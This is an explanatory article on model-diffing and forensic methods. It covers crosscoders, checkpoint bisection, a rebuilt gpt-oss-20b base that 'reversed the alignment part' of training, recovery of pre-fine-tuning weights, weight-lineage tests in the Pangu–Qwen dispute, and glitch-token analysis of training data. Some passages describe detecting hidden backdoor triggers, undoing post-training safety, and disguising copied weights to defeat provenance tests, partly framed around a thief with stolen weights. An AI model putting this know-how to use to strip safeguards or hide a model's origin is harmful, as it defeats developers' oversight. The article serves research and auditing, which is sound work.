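With α = 2, a token that scores 3 in the fine-tuned model and 1 in the reference gets a new score of 7. Words that the fine-tuned model scores higher than the reference does, but would almost never produce, can then appear in its answers. Adversarial decoding matched truncation on AuditBench. It also worked without the base model when a model running under a safety prompt served as the reference. This second result matters more to someone with only one set of weights. Kocher and colleagues point out that in an earlier method of this type, if the revealing words are very unlikely, the α needed to bring them up may be large enough to make the text incoherent.

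### Crosscoders list the changes separately

When training has changed many things at once, an investigator would prefer a list of changes to a single average. A crosscoder tries to provide one. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models together, which describes both models' activations with one shared list of features but gives each feature a separate vector d in each model. The length of the vector shows how much the feature contributes there. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which adapts the method to narrow fine-tuning, compares the two lengths like this:

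R = ‖d_ref‖ / (‖d_ref‖ + ‖d_ft‖)

If both lengths are 3, R is 0.5 and the models share the feature. If the length is 0.1 in the reference model and 3.9 in the fine-tuned model, R is 0.025 and training may have added the feature.

Some of these apparent additions are false. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes two ways this can happen. The usual training procedure favors short vectors, so it can shrink a feature's vector to zero in the reference even though the feature is weakly present there. The crosscoder may also use other features to represent the same content in the reference.

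Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes a version that reserves part of the list for features found in only one model and can compare models with different architectures. When the researchers compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, they found a feature in Qwen for the Chinese Communist Party's position. Suppressing it made Qwen discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do, and amplifying it made Qwen write propaganda. The feature appeared in all five runs of the method. They found a similar feature in a small DeepSeek model, which may have inherited it from Qwen3-8B, the model it was built on.

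This gets closer to the mechanism of censorship than a list of forbidden topics does, but, as Anthropic acknowledges, it does not show whether the feature came from a deliberate decision or from the training data. One comparison can also produce thousands of features found in only one of the models, few of them important, and the method had not yet been applied to a frontier model. It may not be worth the trouble if the goal is only to describe differences, since *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that an improved method based on a language model performed about as well as one based on sparse autoencoders, and usually described the differences in more general terms. But an operator who wants to suppress a behavior directly needs a method that identifies something inside the model to suppress.

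### What a series of checkpoints adds

Comparing two models shows what changed between them but not when. Suppose a developer saved 1,000 checkpoints, and a habit is present in the last but not the first. If the model never lost the habit after acquiring it, an investigator can test the middle checkpoint, discard the half that cannot contain the change, and repeat. About ten tests are enough to find the two neighboring checkpoints between which the habit appeared, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

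The developer can then look up what else changed at that point. If the habit appeared soon after a new reward was introduced, the reward may be the cause. Intermediate samples can also suggest how a habit spread, as they did with OpenAI's goblins.

Checkpoints may be far apart. If they are 1,000 steps apart and each step uses 4 million tokens, the model trains on 4 billion tokens between them. If the model is one of the fully open Olmo models, an outsider could search that text. With checkpoints but no data or log, an outsider would learn only roughly when the habit appeared.

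Even a developer may find that several changes were introduced at once. Anthropic suggests that comparing the sycophantic GPT-4o with its predecessor might have exposed the sycophancy before release. But the comparison could hardly have shown which of the update's combined changes caused it.

Automatic checks of each new checkpoint may also miss unfamiliar kinds of faults. The main method in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* scored 0.23 at detecting hidden triggers, where guessing gives 0.5. The score rose to 0.72 when the method had a known example of such a trigger for comparison.

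## gpt-oss-20b: rebuilding a missing base model

All these comparisons need a reference model, which some developers never release. OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025 only as finished reasoning models. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) compares the final layers of the base and assistant versions of two small models to see what post-training changed. It could not include gpt-oss-120b because that model has no public base.

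Less than two weeks after the release, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech who also worked at Meta, tried to rebuild the missing base of the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. A little further training made gpt-oss-20b continue ordinary text again. The retrained model behaves much like a base model, but it is a poor reference for learning what OpenAI's post-training did.

### Four days of training on web text

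Morris first tried to get this kind of text out of gpt-oss with clever prompts, which didn't work. According to VentureBeat (2025), he changed his approach after talking with John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who was by then chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines. The idea was that if most of what the model learned in pretraining was still in its weights, a small low-rank correction might recover it.

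Morris published the recipe under the username jxm on the model's public download page, *gpt-oss-20b-base*. He trained a rank-16 LoRA on three of the 24 layers and froze the rest of the model. The LoRA had 60,162,048 trainable parameters, or 0.3 percent of the model's 20,974,919,232. He trained it on about 20,000 documents from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, in 1,500 steps of 16 samples each. No sample was longer than 8,192 tokens, so training used at most 197 million tokens. Morris kept the format close to that of pretraining so that the model would return to writing free text without learning anything new. He then merged the LoRA into the weights.

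Training took four days on eight Nvidia H200 processors, or 768 GPU-hours. *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* quotes OpenAI's figures of 2.1 million hours on the slightly older H100 for gpt-oss-120b and almost ten times fewer for gpt-oss-20b. Morris therefore used less than half a percent of the GPU time that went into the original. The training still took some skill because the standard software kept crashing, and he had to write his own program to save progress and skip batches that might overload the memory.

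When he gave the new model the question "What is the capital of France?", it continued with more quiz questions instead of answering, such as who the president of Peru is and how many ounces are in a pound. This is reasonable for a base model, because such a question on a web page is often part of a list. Given the first line of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", it wrote the next two lines correctly, garbled the next and then made up its own. It also reproduced passages from three of six books word for word. It probably learned these passages in OpenAI's pretraining, since 20,000 web documents are unlikely to have included them.

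### Why a small correction might be enough

Post-training may not change the weights much. *Shadow-FT* (2025) reports that the weights of the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B differ by less than 2 percent on average. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* compared LoRA, which trains a low-rank correction to the weights, at ranks from 1 to 512 with training that adjusts all the weights, and found that LoRA works well under the conditions of most post-training. If a low-rank correction can turn a base model into an assistant, another might reverse most of the change. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its post-training changed gpt-oss-20b as little as Meta's changed Llama, because measuring the change requires the base model.

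A commenter called fallpeak suggested a more specific reason in a Hacker News thread that frontpage mirrors. On this account, post-training teaches a model how an assistant character responds, and also to assume that every prompt is part of a conversation with that character. The assumption is unusually strong in gpt-oss, and fallpeak thought Morris had removed the assumption but not the character. A simplified formula shows how much this could change:

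P(next token) = c · P_chat + (1 − c) · P_text

Here c is how strongly the model treats its input as a conversation. Suppose, after the question about France, P_chat gives "Paris" a probability of 90 percent and P_text gives it 5 percent. If c is 0.99, the model outputs "Paris" 89 percent of the time. If training lowers c to 0.01, this falls to about 6 percent, even though P_chat and P_text have not changed. A real network has no single number like c, but a small correction could have a similar effect.

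The remaining assistant behavior fits this explanation. When a prompt labels its speakers "Human" and "Assistant", Morris's model sometimes still responds like a polite chatbot. With OpenAI's chat template, it can still work through reasoning tasks, but it does so less well than the original and refuses fewer requests.

### The dispute over what Morris had recovered

Morris announced that he had "basically reversed the alignment part of LLM training". NitpickLawyer, a commenter in the thread, replied that the model was not a base model and that Morris had not extracted anything, only fine-tuned a model and mislabeled the result. Another commenter, fallpeak, liked the work but also thought it inaccurate to call the result a base model. Morris responded that he did not claim to have recovered the base model's weights, but that he had recovered its distribution "with some error".

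A model's distribution is the set of probabilities it gives to every possible next token after any text. Two models with different weights can have the same distribution, so Morris's claim is coherent. The usual measure of the error is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(v) ln[p(v) / q(v)]

Here p(v) is the probability that the true base gives to token v, and q(v) is the probability that the rebuilt model gives it. If the two models give every token the same probability, D is zero. If the true base gives two tokens 50 percent each and the rebuilt model gives them 80 and 20 percent, D is 0.22. Only OpenAI has p, so nobody else can calculate D for Morris's model or tell whether the error is small or large.

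The samples also don't show whether Morris's model matches OpenAI's original base. A polite reply to a prompt labeled "Human" and "Assistant" may be left over from post-training, but a true base model might also write one, since it has probably seen many such transcripts. OpenAI's base may also have been trained on instruction data, as GLM 4's may have been. In a discussion of *Base LLMs refuse too*, a commenter points out that Alibaba's report on Qwen2 describes using such data, along with synthetic data from an earlier Qwen model. If OpenAI did something similar, its real base would write less like a web page than Morris's model does. Some apparent errors in the rebuilt model could then be accurate, and some of its most natural web text could be due to FineWeb.

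The obvious way to test this recipe is to apply it to an assistant whose base model is public and compare the rebuilt base with the real one. Morris told VentureBeat that he planned to continue with models like Qwen's, but no such comparison seems to have been published. Three studies from 2026 come close, because the researchers had the true starting model.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes training models on one dataset for 128 to 1,024 steps, then training them in the opposite direction until their behavior scored the same as at the start. The models still gave the first dataset a higher probability than the original model did, on every task and in all three repetitions, and longer initial training generally left a stronger trace. OpenAI's post-training was surely much longer than 1,024 steps of fine-tuning, so Morris's model probably retains much of its effect.

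*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) looks at the weights. The researchers changed a model's behavior by making a known edit E to its weights, and later fine-tuning, which changed the weights by U, brought the old behavior back. They then calculated how much of the edit the fine-tuning had canceled:

rev = −⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²

The value of rev is 1 if fine-tuning removed the edit completely and 0 if it removed none of it. For example, if E is (10, 0) and U is (−0.01, 3), rev is 0.1 / 100, or 0.1 percent. The weights have moved by about 3 units, but almost entirely at right angles to the edit. The real results were similar. Across 20 runs, fine-tuning canceled an average of 0.09 percent of the edit and at most 0.79 percent. A model can therefore recover its earlier behavior without its weights returning close to their earlier values.

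The third study, *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026), tests a method for undoing edits that changed a single fact in a model. The researchers note that success on the prompts used for the reversal could just mean that the model had learned to give the original output for those prompts. They therefore also tested the repaired model on the prompts from the original edit, and there too it was much closer to the pretrained model than the edited version had been. A fair test of Morris's recipe would likewise need text unlike FineWeb, such as computer code or Chinese news.

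### What a difference from the rebuilt model measures

For an investigator, the trouble is clearest in the weights. Let P be the change that OpenAI's post-training made and L the change that Morris made:

W_released = W_base + P

W_rebuilt = W_released + L

W_released − W_rebuilt = −L

P is in both models, so it cancels out. Subtracting one set of weights from the other gives Morris's LoRA with the sign reversed, and zero in the layers he left frozen. The differences in activations also come entirely from his training.

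This rules out some useful tools. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) found that fine-tuning often damages abilities it was not meant to change. In 13 of 14 combinations of model and task, at least one benchmark score collapsed. Its repair uses a form of SVD truncation to keep only the stronger components of the difference between the fine-tuned model and its base. This takes minutes on one GPU and needs no data. But if someone used Morris's model as the base, the difference would be −L. The repaired model would fall between his version and OpenAI's, and it would keep any damage from OpenAI's post-training because both versions contain it.

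The method in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) also needs the weights from before fine-tuning. It looks for data that would work as well for fine-tuning as the data the developer used. If it started from Morris's rebuilt model, it would look for text that turns that model back into OpenAI's. Conversations might well do that, but they wouldn't necessarily resemble the ones OpenAI used.

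Comparing what the two models write is a little more informative. Suppose gpt-oss-20b overuses a certain word and the rebuilt model does not. OpenAI's base model may never have had the habit, or the FineWeb training may have suppressed it. If both models overuse the word, the habit may come from pretraining or from a part of post-training that Morris's correction didn't undo. Neither result shows which stage of training produced the habit. With Gemma, the researchers had Google's real base model and could at least compare the stages.

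The comparison can still show that a habit depends on the model treating its input as a conversation, which helps describe the fault. The rebuilt model may also help researchers extract memorized text, as with the three books, and so learn about the pretraining data.

### Recovering the earlier weights themselves

In some circumstances it is possible to get the original weights back almost exactly. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, describe a method called Spectral DeTuning, which requires several models that someone made from the same original with LoRA. Each weight matrix in copy i is then the sum of a shared original and a low-rank correction:

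W′ᵢ = W + Mᵢ

The method starts by averaging the copies to get a first estimate of W, then alternates between two steps:

1. Subtract the current estimate of W from each copy and use SVD to keep only the strongest pieces of the difference, as many as the rank of the LoRA. This gives an estimate of each Mᵢ.
2. Subtract each estimated Mᵢ from its copy and average the results. This gives a better estimate of W.

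A small example shows why the estimate improves. Suppose the original matrix has 5s on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and each of three fine-tuned copies adds 3 to a different diagonal entry. The copies have diagonals of (8, 5, 5), (5, 8, 5) and (5, 5, 8), so their average is (6, 6, 6), which is 1 too high in each position. The first copy differs from this average by (2, −1, −1). The strongest piece of that difference is the 2, and subtracting it from the copy leaves (6, 5, 5). The same step turns the other two copies into (5, 6, 5) and (5, 5, 6), so the new average is 5.33 in each position. The next round gives 5.11, and each further round divides the error by three.

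Horwitz and colleagues measured accuracy as the base-10 logarithm of the mean squared error in each layer's weights, averaged over the layers. Lower values are better, and a decrease of 1 means the squared error is ten times smaller.

| Model | Copies used | Error of a fine-tuned copy | Error after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer (image classifier) | 5 | −4.6 | −15.9 |
| Stable Diffusion (image generator) | 5 | −6.9 | −17.8 |
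| Mistral 7B, supervised fine-tuning | 12 | −8.7 | −16.5 |
| Mistral 7B, preference training | 8 | −9.9 | −22.1 |

In the third row, the typical error in a single weight fell from about 5 in 100,000 to about 6 in a billion. The method needs no training data and doesn't run the model. On a cluster of desktop GPUs, it recovered Mistral's weights in under five minutes. The Stable Diffusion copies came from an online marketplace, so the method also works on models that the researchers did not make. But even very small errors in the weights can matter. Preference-trained Mistral had the lowest error in the table, but its text matched the original's only when the researchers used eight copies.

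One stolen snapshot does not meet the main condition, because any low-rank matrix could be the correction, and subtracting it would give an equally good candidate for the original. The algorithm would take the snapshot as its first estimate, find no difference to remove and return the snapshot unchanged.

A thief who obtained several versions of a model would also need the developer to have made them from the same base with LoRA. In 2024 Horwitz and colleagues knew of no family of foundation models whose developer had done this for alignment. They describe recovery after full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, as probably the hardest case. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two kinds of training leave very different structures in the weight matrices, so a method built on LoRA's low rank may not work after full fine-tuning.

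An operator also can't get around the condition by making more fine-tuned copies. The page for Morris's model lists 125 fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss-20b, and some may be suitable for Spectral DeTuning. But they all start from the model OpenAI released, so the method would recover gpt-oss-20b with its post-training intact. Similarly, a thief who fine-tuned a stolen model a dozen times and ran the method on the results would recover only the stolen model.

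## Pangu and Qwen: establishing a model's lineage from its weights

An operator who cannot rebuild a missing reference model may be able to find one, because developers often start from a model that someone else has released. When they don't say so, the operator's best hope is to establish the model's lineage, meaning the earlier model whose weights its training started from.

A dispute in July 2025 showed that a striking match between two models may not settle whether one was derived from the other. On June 30 the Chinese company Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters. Four days later a group called HonestAGI posted a paper claiming that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

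### A fingerprint made of standard deviations

For the paper, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, took four matrices from each layer's attention mechanism, the part of a model that passes information between tokens. These are the query, key, value and output matrices. They calculated the standard deviation σ of the numbers in each matrix, so a model with 40 layers gives four lists of 40 values. They then measured how closely each list in model A follows the corresponding list in model B:

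ρ = corr([σ₁ᴬ, …, σ_Lᴬ], [σ₁ᴮ, …, σ_Lᴮ])

Here L is the number of layers. If the models have different numbers of layers, interpolation stretches the shorter list.

For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the correlations were 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, an average of 0.927. Most pairs among the 12 models compared were between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues concluded that Huawei had upcycled Qwen. Upcycling turns an ordinary model into a mixture of experts by reusing its weights and training it further. The fingerprint also matched in several cases where the lineage was already known, including a Qwen mixture of experts that Alibaba had upcycled from a smaller model. Pangu's tokenizer differs from Qwen's, but this doesn't rule out upcycling because a developer can replace a tokenizer.

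Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim the next day. The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied…* (2025) quotes the lab's statement that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the lab acknowledged that some of the code came from other open-source models. The lab also pointed to its new architecture. Huawei's technical report, *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), is about the uneven workloads that arise when a model's experts run on different chips. But a new way of arranging experts is not evidence against upcycling, since a developer could build the new design from existing weights.

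According to TMTPost's *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model*, commenters on Chinese developer forums argued that the standard deviations used in the fingerprint are not enough to show that two models are related. dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, relayed further criticisms that the method finds correlations between unrelated models and that the paper cites studies that don't exist.

The paper's own figures support the first of these criticisms. Unrelated models have correlations between 0.3 and 0.7, which would be near zero if the fingerprint reflected only lineage. One likely reason is that standard deviations tend to change gradually from the first layer to the last. Suppose the values in four layers are 1, 2, 3 and 4 in one model and 2, 3, 5 and 6 in an unrelated one. The correlation is 0.99 because both lists rise fairly steadily.

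It therefore matters how often unrelated models reach a correlation of 0.927, but 12 models form only 66 pairs, too few to measure a small probability. Correlations within the Qwen family went as high as 0.9, even though the Qwen models in the comparison differ in size and Alibaba presumably trained most of them separately. A similar training recipe might produce much of the resemblance.

The argument is also partly circular. Huawei's report describes training on 13 trillion tokens, and Yoon and colleagues treat the match with Qwen as proof that their fingerprint survives that much training. But the match can show this only if Pangu did come from Qwen, and they give no known case in which the fingerprint survived so much further training.

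HonestAGI's page soon disappeared from GitHub, although, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*, an archived copy remained. *LLM-Fingerprint*, by sweetsky123, is a repost of the page with later comparisons. Pangu also resembled Qwen2.5-14B in its normalization weights, the size of its activations on sample text, and the bias terms added to the query, key and value calculations. Most open models no longer use these bias terms. But according to the page, some other models overlap in their value and output matrices, the two with the highest correlations in Pangu's case.

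TMTPost reports that Huawei's code contained a leftover copyright notice from the Qwen team. Borrowed code could explain why both models have the same unusual bias terms, but not why the values of those terms follow similar patterns after training. The additional matches so strengthen HonestAGI's case somewhat, though they rely on the same kind of statistic, and nobody has calculated how often that statistic would mislead. An anonymous person claiming to work on Pangu also accused Huawei of cloning Qwen models, and HonestAGI said it had received similar messages that it could not verify.

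Huawei reused some code, but whether it reused Qwen's weights is not settled. Alibaba had not commented when TMTPost published its report. Early checkpoints could provide much better evidence, because a model trained from scratch begins with random weights. TechNode's *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026) reports that Huawei released the training code for a later Pangu model in September 2026, but that code cannot be used to determine which weights Pangu Pro MoE started from.

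### Why the order of hidden units gives a copy away

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) introduced a sounder method before the dispute began. The method tests whether two models started from separate random weights and gives the probability of a false match.

Each layer of a language model has a feed-forward part with thousands of hidden units, each with its own incoming and outgoing weights. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the model's output. Developers draw every unit's starting weights from the same random distribution, and the usual training procedures treat all units alike. The units are therefore what statisticians call exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, both before and after training.

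If two models started separately, unit 17 in one is no more likely to resemble unit 17 in the other than to resemble any other unit there. But in a fine-tuned copy, unit 17 began as the original's unit 17 and usually still resembles it.

The simplest version of the test measures how similar the two models' weights are, shuffles the units of one model T times, and measures the similarity again after each shuffle:

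p = (1 + number of shuffled copies at least as similar) / (T + 1)

With 99 shuffles there are 100 orders to compare, counting the real one. If the models are independent, the real order has a 1 in 100 chance of giving the highest similarity, so p is 0.01 when it does.

Smaller p-values would take a great many shuffles, so Zhu and colleagues also use a faster method. A program pairs each unit in one model with a unit in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. The Spearman rank correlation then measures how close the pairing is to the original order:

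r = 1 − 6Σd² / [h(h² − 1)]

Here h is the number of units and d is how far each unit's partner is from the expected position. If a layer has four units and the pairing is 1, 2, 4, 3, the distances are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so r is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. One in six random pairings would score at least that high. But a layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 hidden units, and at that size even a correlation of 0.1 would practically never occur by chance. The method then combines the results from all the layers.

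The test depends only on the random starting weights, so two models that start from different weights should not falsely match, even if they share the same training data and recipe. To check this, Zhu and colleagues trained two Olmo models that differed only in their starting weights and data order. The table shows the results for these models and some public ones.

| Models compared | Related? | p-value |
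|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and Llemma 7B | Yes | Practically zero |
| Llama 2 7B and the original Llama 7B | No | 0.60 |
| Llama 2 70B and Miqu-70B | Yes | Practically zero |
| Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B | No | 0.57 |
| Two Olmo models after 18 billion tokens | No | 0.82 |

"Practically zero" means about 10⁻³⁰⁸ or less, the limit of what the software could represent. Llemma is a mathematics model made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as in its original training. Miqu-70B is a leaked model from the French company Mistral. In the main experiment, Zhu and colleagues compared 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 7B. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the test correctly identified all 69.

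### Weights that someone has disguised

A person who wants to hide a copy can defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning. The model gives the same answers, but unit 17 might now be in position 902. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for such cases, which uses the fact that the feed-forward part of most current models multiplies two signals for each unit:

output = D[s(Gx) ⊙ Ux]

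Here x is the vector of incoming activations, and G and U are weight matrices with one row for each hidden unit. The function s is applied to each value separately, ⊙ multiplies the two signals unit by unit, and D combines the results. Row 17 of G and row 17 of U belong to the same hidden unit, so moving one without moving the other to the same position changes the model's output.

The test runs both models on the same text and pairs their units twice, once using Gx and once using Ux. If one model is a shuffled copy of the other, the two pairings match, so if Gx pairs unit 17 with unit 902, Ux does too. If the models are unrelated, the pairings agree only by chance. The rank correlation measures how well they agree.

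Zhu and colleagues could not prove that the result is a true p-value, but it behaved like one. For the 141 unrelated pairs, the values were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, and for the related pairs, they were practically zero. The researchers also tried a stronger disguise on Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2. They replaced its feed-forward layers one at a time with new layers twice as wide, which they trained from random weights to imitate the originals. The test still linked each new layer to Llama 2.

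The test can also compare models with different architectures and show which parts they share. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by cutting down Llama 3.1 8B, and the test identified which layers of the larger model Meta had probably kept. In the first layer, the 8,192 remaining units were spread across the original 14,336.

This test would suit the Pangu dispute better than HonestAGI's fingerprint because it could compare thousands of units in each layer instead of one standard deviation per matrix. A match would be strong evidence that Huawei had reused Qwen's weights. Failing to find a match would be less conclusive, because Pangu's 13 trillion training tokens would be about 17 times as much further training as Llemma had.

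Newer methods are quicker and also work on disguised weights. The best result published in 2026 may be in *AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026), which perfectly separated 60 related pairs of models from 90 unrelated pairs. The related pairs covered six kinds of later training or modification. The method first matches the two models' dimensions, much as Zhu and colleagues match hidden units. It then compares the pattern of similarities within each weight matrix, which stays the same when the matrix is rotated. A comparison takes less than 30 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

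A method with no false matches in 90 unrelated pairs could still falsely match about 3 percent of unrelated pairs. At that rate, an operator who compared a stolen model with 200 public ones might get six false matches, and would be wise to check every match with Zhu and colleagues' test.

Other researchers look for quantities that a disguise cannot change. Wang, Ma and colleagues apply singular value decomposition to products of attention matrices. Changes to two matrices can cancel out when the model multiplies them, so the product is harder to disguise than either matrix. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) uses similar spectral fingerprints to trace lineage.

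### Faults can pass between models that share no weights

In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers. The new model may answer like the other without having similar weights, and Zhu and colleagues count the two as independent if they started from separate random weights. The imitation layers in Vicuna are much closer copies than a model trained on finished text, because the researchers trained each one to reproduce the internal output of a single layer.

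The smaller DeepSeek-R1 shows why this matters for diagnosis. It refused to discuss topics that Llama 3.3 discussed freely. A lineage test should link its weights to Llama, which doesn't have this fault. The test would show no connection to the full R1, even though the smaller model was trained on the full R1's answers.

A test that finds shared weights may not show which model came first. Zhu and colleagues' test cannot distinguish a parent from a sibling. If two companies fine-tune the same base model and both introduce the same fault in the same way, an operator comparing the two models will miss it because it cancels out of the difference, just as OpenAI's post-training did with Morris's rebuilt model. If only one company introduced the fault, the difference contains it but does not show which company's training caused it. Release dates and public documents may help, but a developer that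 hides a model's origin may also misreport its history.

### How much a known relative helps

A public relative is most valuable as a reference model for model diffing, provided it is close enough to the model being diagnosed. If Pangu did come from Qwen, the differences between them would include the conversion to a mixture of experts and the changes from up to 13 trillion tokens of training, so a single fault would be hard to find.

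Tools built for a related model may also work on the model under investigation. AuditBench's investigators examined fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.3 and got some use out of sparse autoencoders built for the original, so an operator can reasonably try such tools before building new ones. The more training separates the two models, the less the operator should trust the tools' labels.

Researchers may already have documented the relative's faults, too. An operator with a suspected descendant of Qwen2.5, for example, could check with little work whether it also completes MATH-500 problems from memory. If it does, that would suggest where the fault came from. But a descendant may have lost a fault during later training or acquired it again from another source.

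Closed frontier models probably offer few such opportunities, because their closest relatives are likely to be the developer's own earlier versions, base models and checkpoints, which are also closed. A thief who took several of these could use a lineage test to sort them into families, but someone with a single snapshot can compare it only with public models. If the developer trained the model from scratch and never released a version of it, no public model will match.

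If a closed relative is available only through a paid service, the operator can compare its answers with those of the stolen model, but not its weights or activations. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes tests that can establish from a model's outputs whether it is independent of another, but they require the training data of one of the models, which the operator does not have.

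One exception is Miqu-70B, a leaked model with a public relative, and a company that builds its product on open weights could suffer a similar leak. A frontier developer may also release an open model related to its closed ones, as OpenAI might have done with gpt-oss. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether gpt-oss shares weights with any of its closed models, and if it was only trained on their outputs, these tests would probably find no match. An operator using a method as fast as the one Zeng et al. describe could check a stolen model against several hundred public models in a few hours, so the search is worthwhile even when a match is unlikely.

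## gpt-oss: inferring training data and recipe from weights and tokenizer

An operator who finds no public relative of a model can still find some evidence of how it was trained in the model's own files. OpenAI disclosed little about gpt-oss's training data except that it contained trillions of tokens and focused on science, coding and general knowledge. In September 2025 an outside researcher studied the released weights and found good evidence that the training data included phrases from Chinese adult websites, and that the a closed model, GPT-5, was trained on such phrases too. Other researchers have estimated the mix of languages in a tokenizer's training data, selected public documents that could substitute for undisclosed training data, and sampled post-training problems from finished models. These methods recover parts of the data much better than they recover the developer's decisions.

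### Tokens a model never learned to use

A model begins by looking up each token in a table, where every token has its own row of numbers, called its embedding. In gpt-oss the table has 201,088 rows of 2,880 numbers. The norm of an embedding is its length as a vector:

‖e‖ = √(e₁² + e₂² + … + e₂₈₈₀²)

An embedding with only two numbers, 3 and 4, would have a norm of 5.

Training adjusts a row mainly when its token appears in the text. If a token never appears, its row stays close to its random starting values or shrinks, and the model may respond to the token with nonsense. Researchers call these glitch tokens. They exist because developers usually build the tokenizer separately, from a smaller collection of text that may not match the training data. In 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins described the most famous example, the username "SolidGoldMagikarp", which had its own entry in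 the vocabulary of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) automated the search for under-trained tokens. They list the tokens whose embeddings look unused, then prompt the model to repeat each one. They count a token as confirmed if the model still gives it a probability below 1 percent. They also compared the embeddings of an open Olmo model with its training data, and found that the embedding norms closely tracked how often each token had appeared, from the rarest to the most common.

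A high number of glitch tokens suggests that a model and its tokenizer were trained on different text. The developers of GPT-NeoX 20B trained the model and its tokenizer on the same text, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 of the 993 tokens they tested as glitch tokens. Olmo has the same tokenizer but was trained on different data, and they confirmed 178 of 993 there.

### What the norms in gpt-oss show

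About 936 tokens in gpt-oss have norms of around 2, while the highest norms are above 200. Nearly all of these low-norm tokens are special tokens that OpenAI reserved for later use. Most of the others are single bytes from F5 to FF, which never occur in UTF-8 text. So in gpt-oss a very low norm does seem to mean that a token was absent from training.

The researcher who examined these norms also suggested that their average could reveal how many steps the training took. The idea depends on weight decay, a common procedure that shrinks weights slightly at every step. If a token never appears, only decay changes its embedding:

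norm after t steps = starting norm × (1 − ηλ)ᵗ

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. If ηλ is 0.00003, a norm of 40 falls to 2 after about 100,000 steps. But developers often exempt embeddings from weight decay, so the norm could equally have started at 2 and never changed. OpenAI has not described the optimizer or the decay, so nobody outside the company can tell which happened.

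This objection undermines the step count but not the conclusion that the tokens were unused. Land and Bartolo expect unused tokens to have low norms either way, because their embeddings shrink toward zero with weight decay and stay at their starting values, which are usually small, without it. The conclusion does require separate tables for input and output tokens, because training adjusts every row of the output table at every step. OpenAI's count of 1.16 billion parameters for this part of the model implies that gpt-oss has two tables, since it matches 2 × 201,088 × 2,880.

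The highest norms are harder to interpret. The English tokens that have them include "accordingly", "code", "Moreover", "logic" and "thereby". The researcher guessed that reinforcement learning on coding may have come last, with weight decay slightly shrinking the embeddings of words that this stage didn't use. Another guess was that training may make larger changes to words that matter for reasoning. No experiment has tested either guess, and a reader objected that too many things affect a norm for it to be conclusive evidence.

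The norms of other tokens count against the guess about coding. Outside English, the highest norms belong to words in Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus, and to phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites. One lottery phrase has a norm of 207.7, nearly as high as the 211.8 for "thereby". That phrase is unlikely to have come up often in coding exercises.

### Asking the models to translate spam

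To test whether the models had learned these phrases, the researcher took the 50 Chinese tokens with the highest norms and asked five OpenAI models to translate each one and name its language. Each model had four attempts per token. GPT-5 succeeded on all four attempts for 18 of the tokens, while all five models failed every attempt for 11 others. Anthropic's Claude 4, used as a control, always answered correctly, presumably because its tokenizer splits the phrases into more ordinary pieces.

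A correct translation is good evidence that the phrase was in the training data. One of the tokens means roughly "watch explicit videos for free", but the model receives it only as the number 162,657. That number doesn't show which characters the token stands for, so the model must have learned the meaning from text that contained the token. Testing whether a particular text was in the training data is called membership inference, and it is usually unreliable for large models. Glitch tokens make it easier because the model cannot work out their meaning from smaller pieces.

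The failures are weaker evidence. The researcher thought the untranslated phrases were unlikely to have been in the training data. But these tokens were chosen for their high norms, and tokens absent from the training data have norms of around 2, so something in training must have changed the chosen tokens.

*Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggests a better-fitting explanation, which is that such phrases are common in pretraining text but rare in later stages of training. Spam also tends to come in long lists. On one Chinese news page in mC4, a public collection of web text, a single gambling phrase appeared 67 times, mostly at the top and bottom of the page. A model could learn from such lists which spam phrases occur together without learning what they mean.

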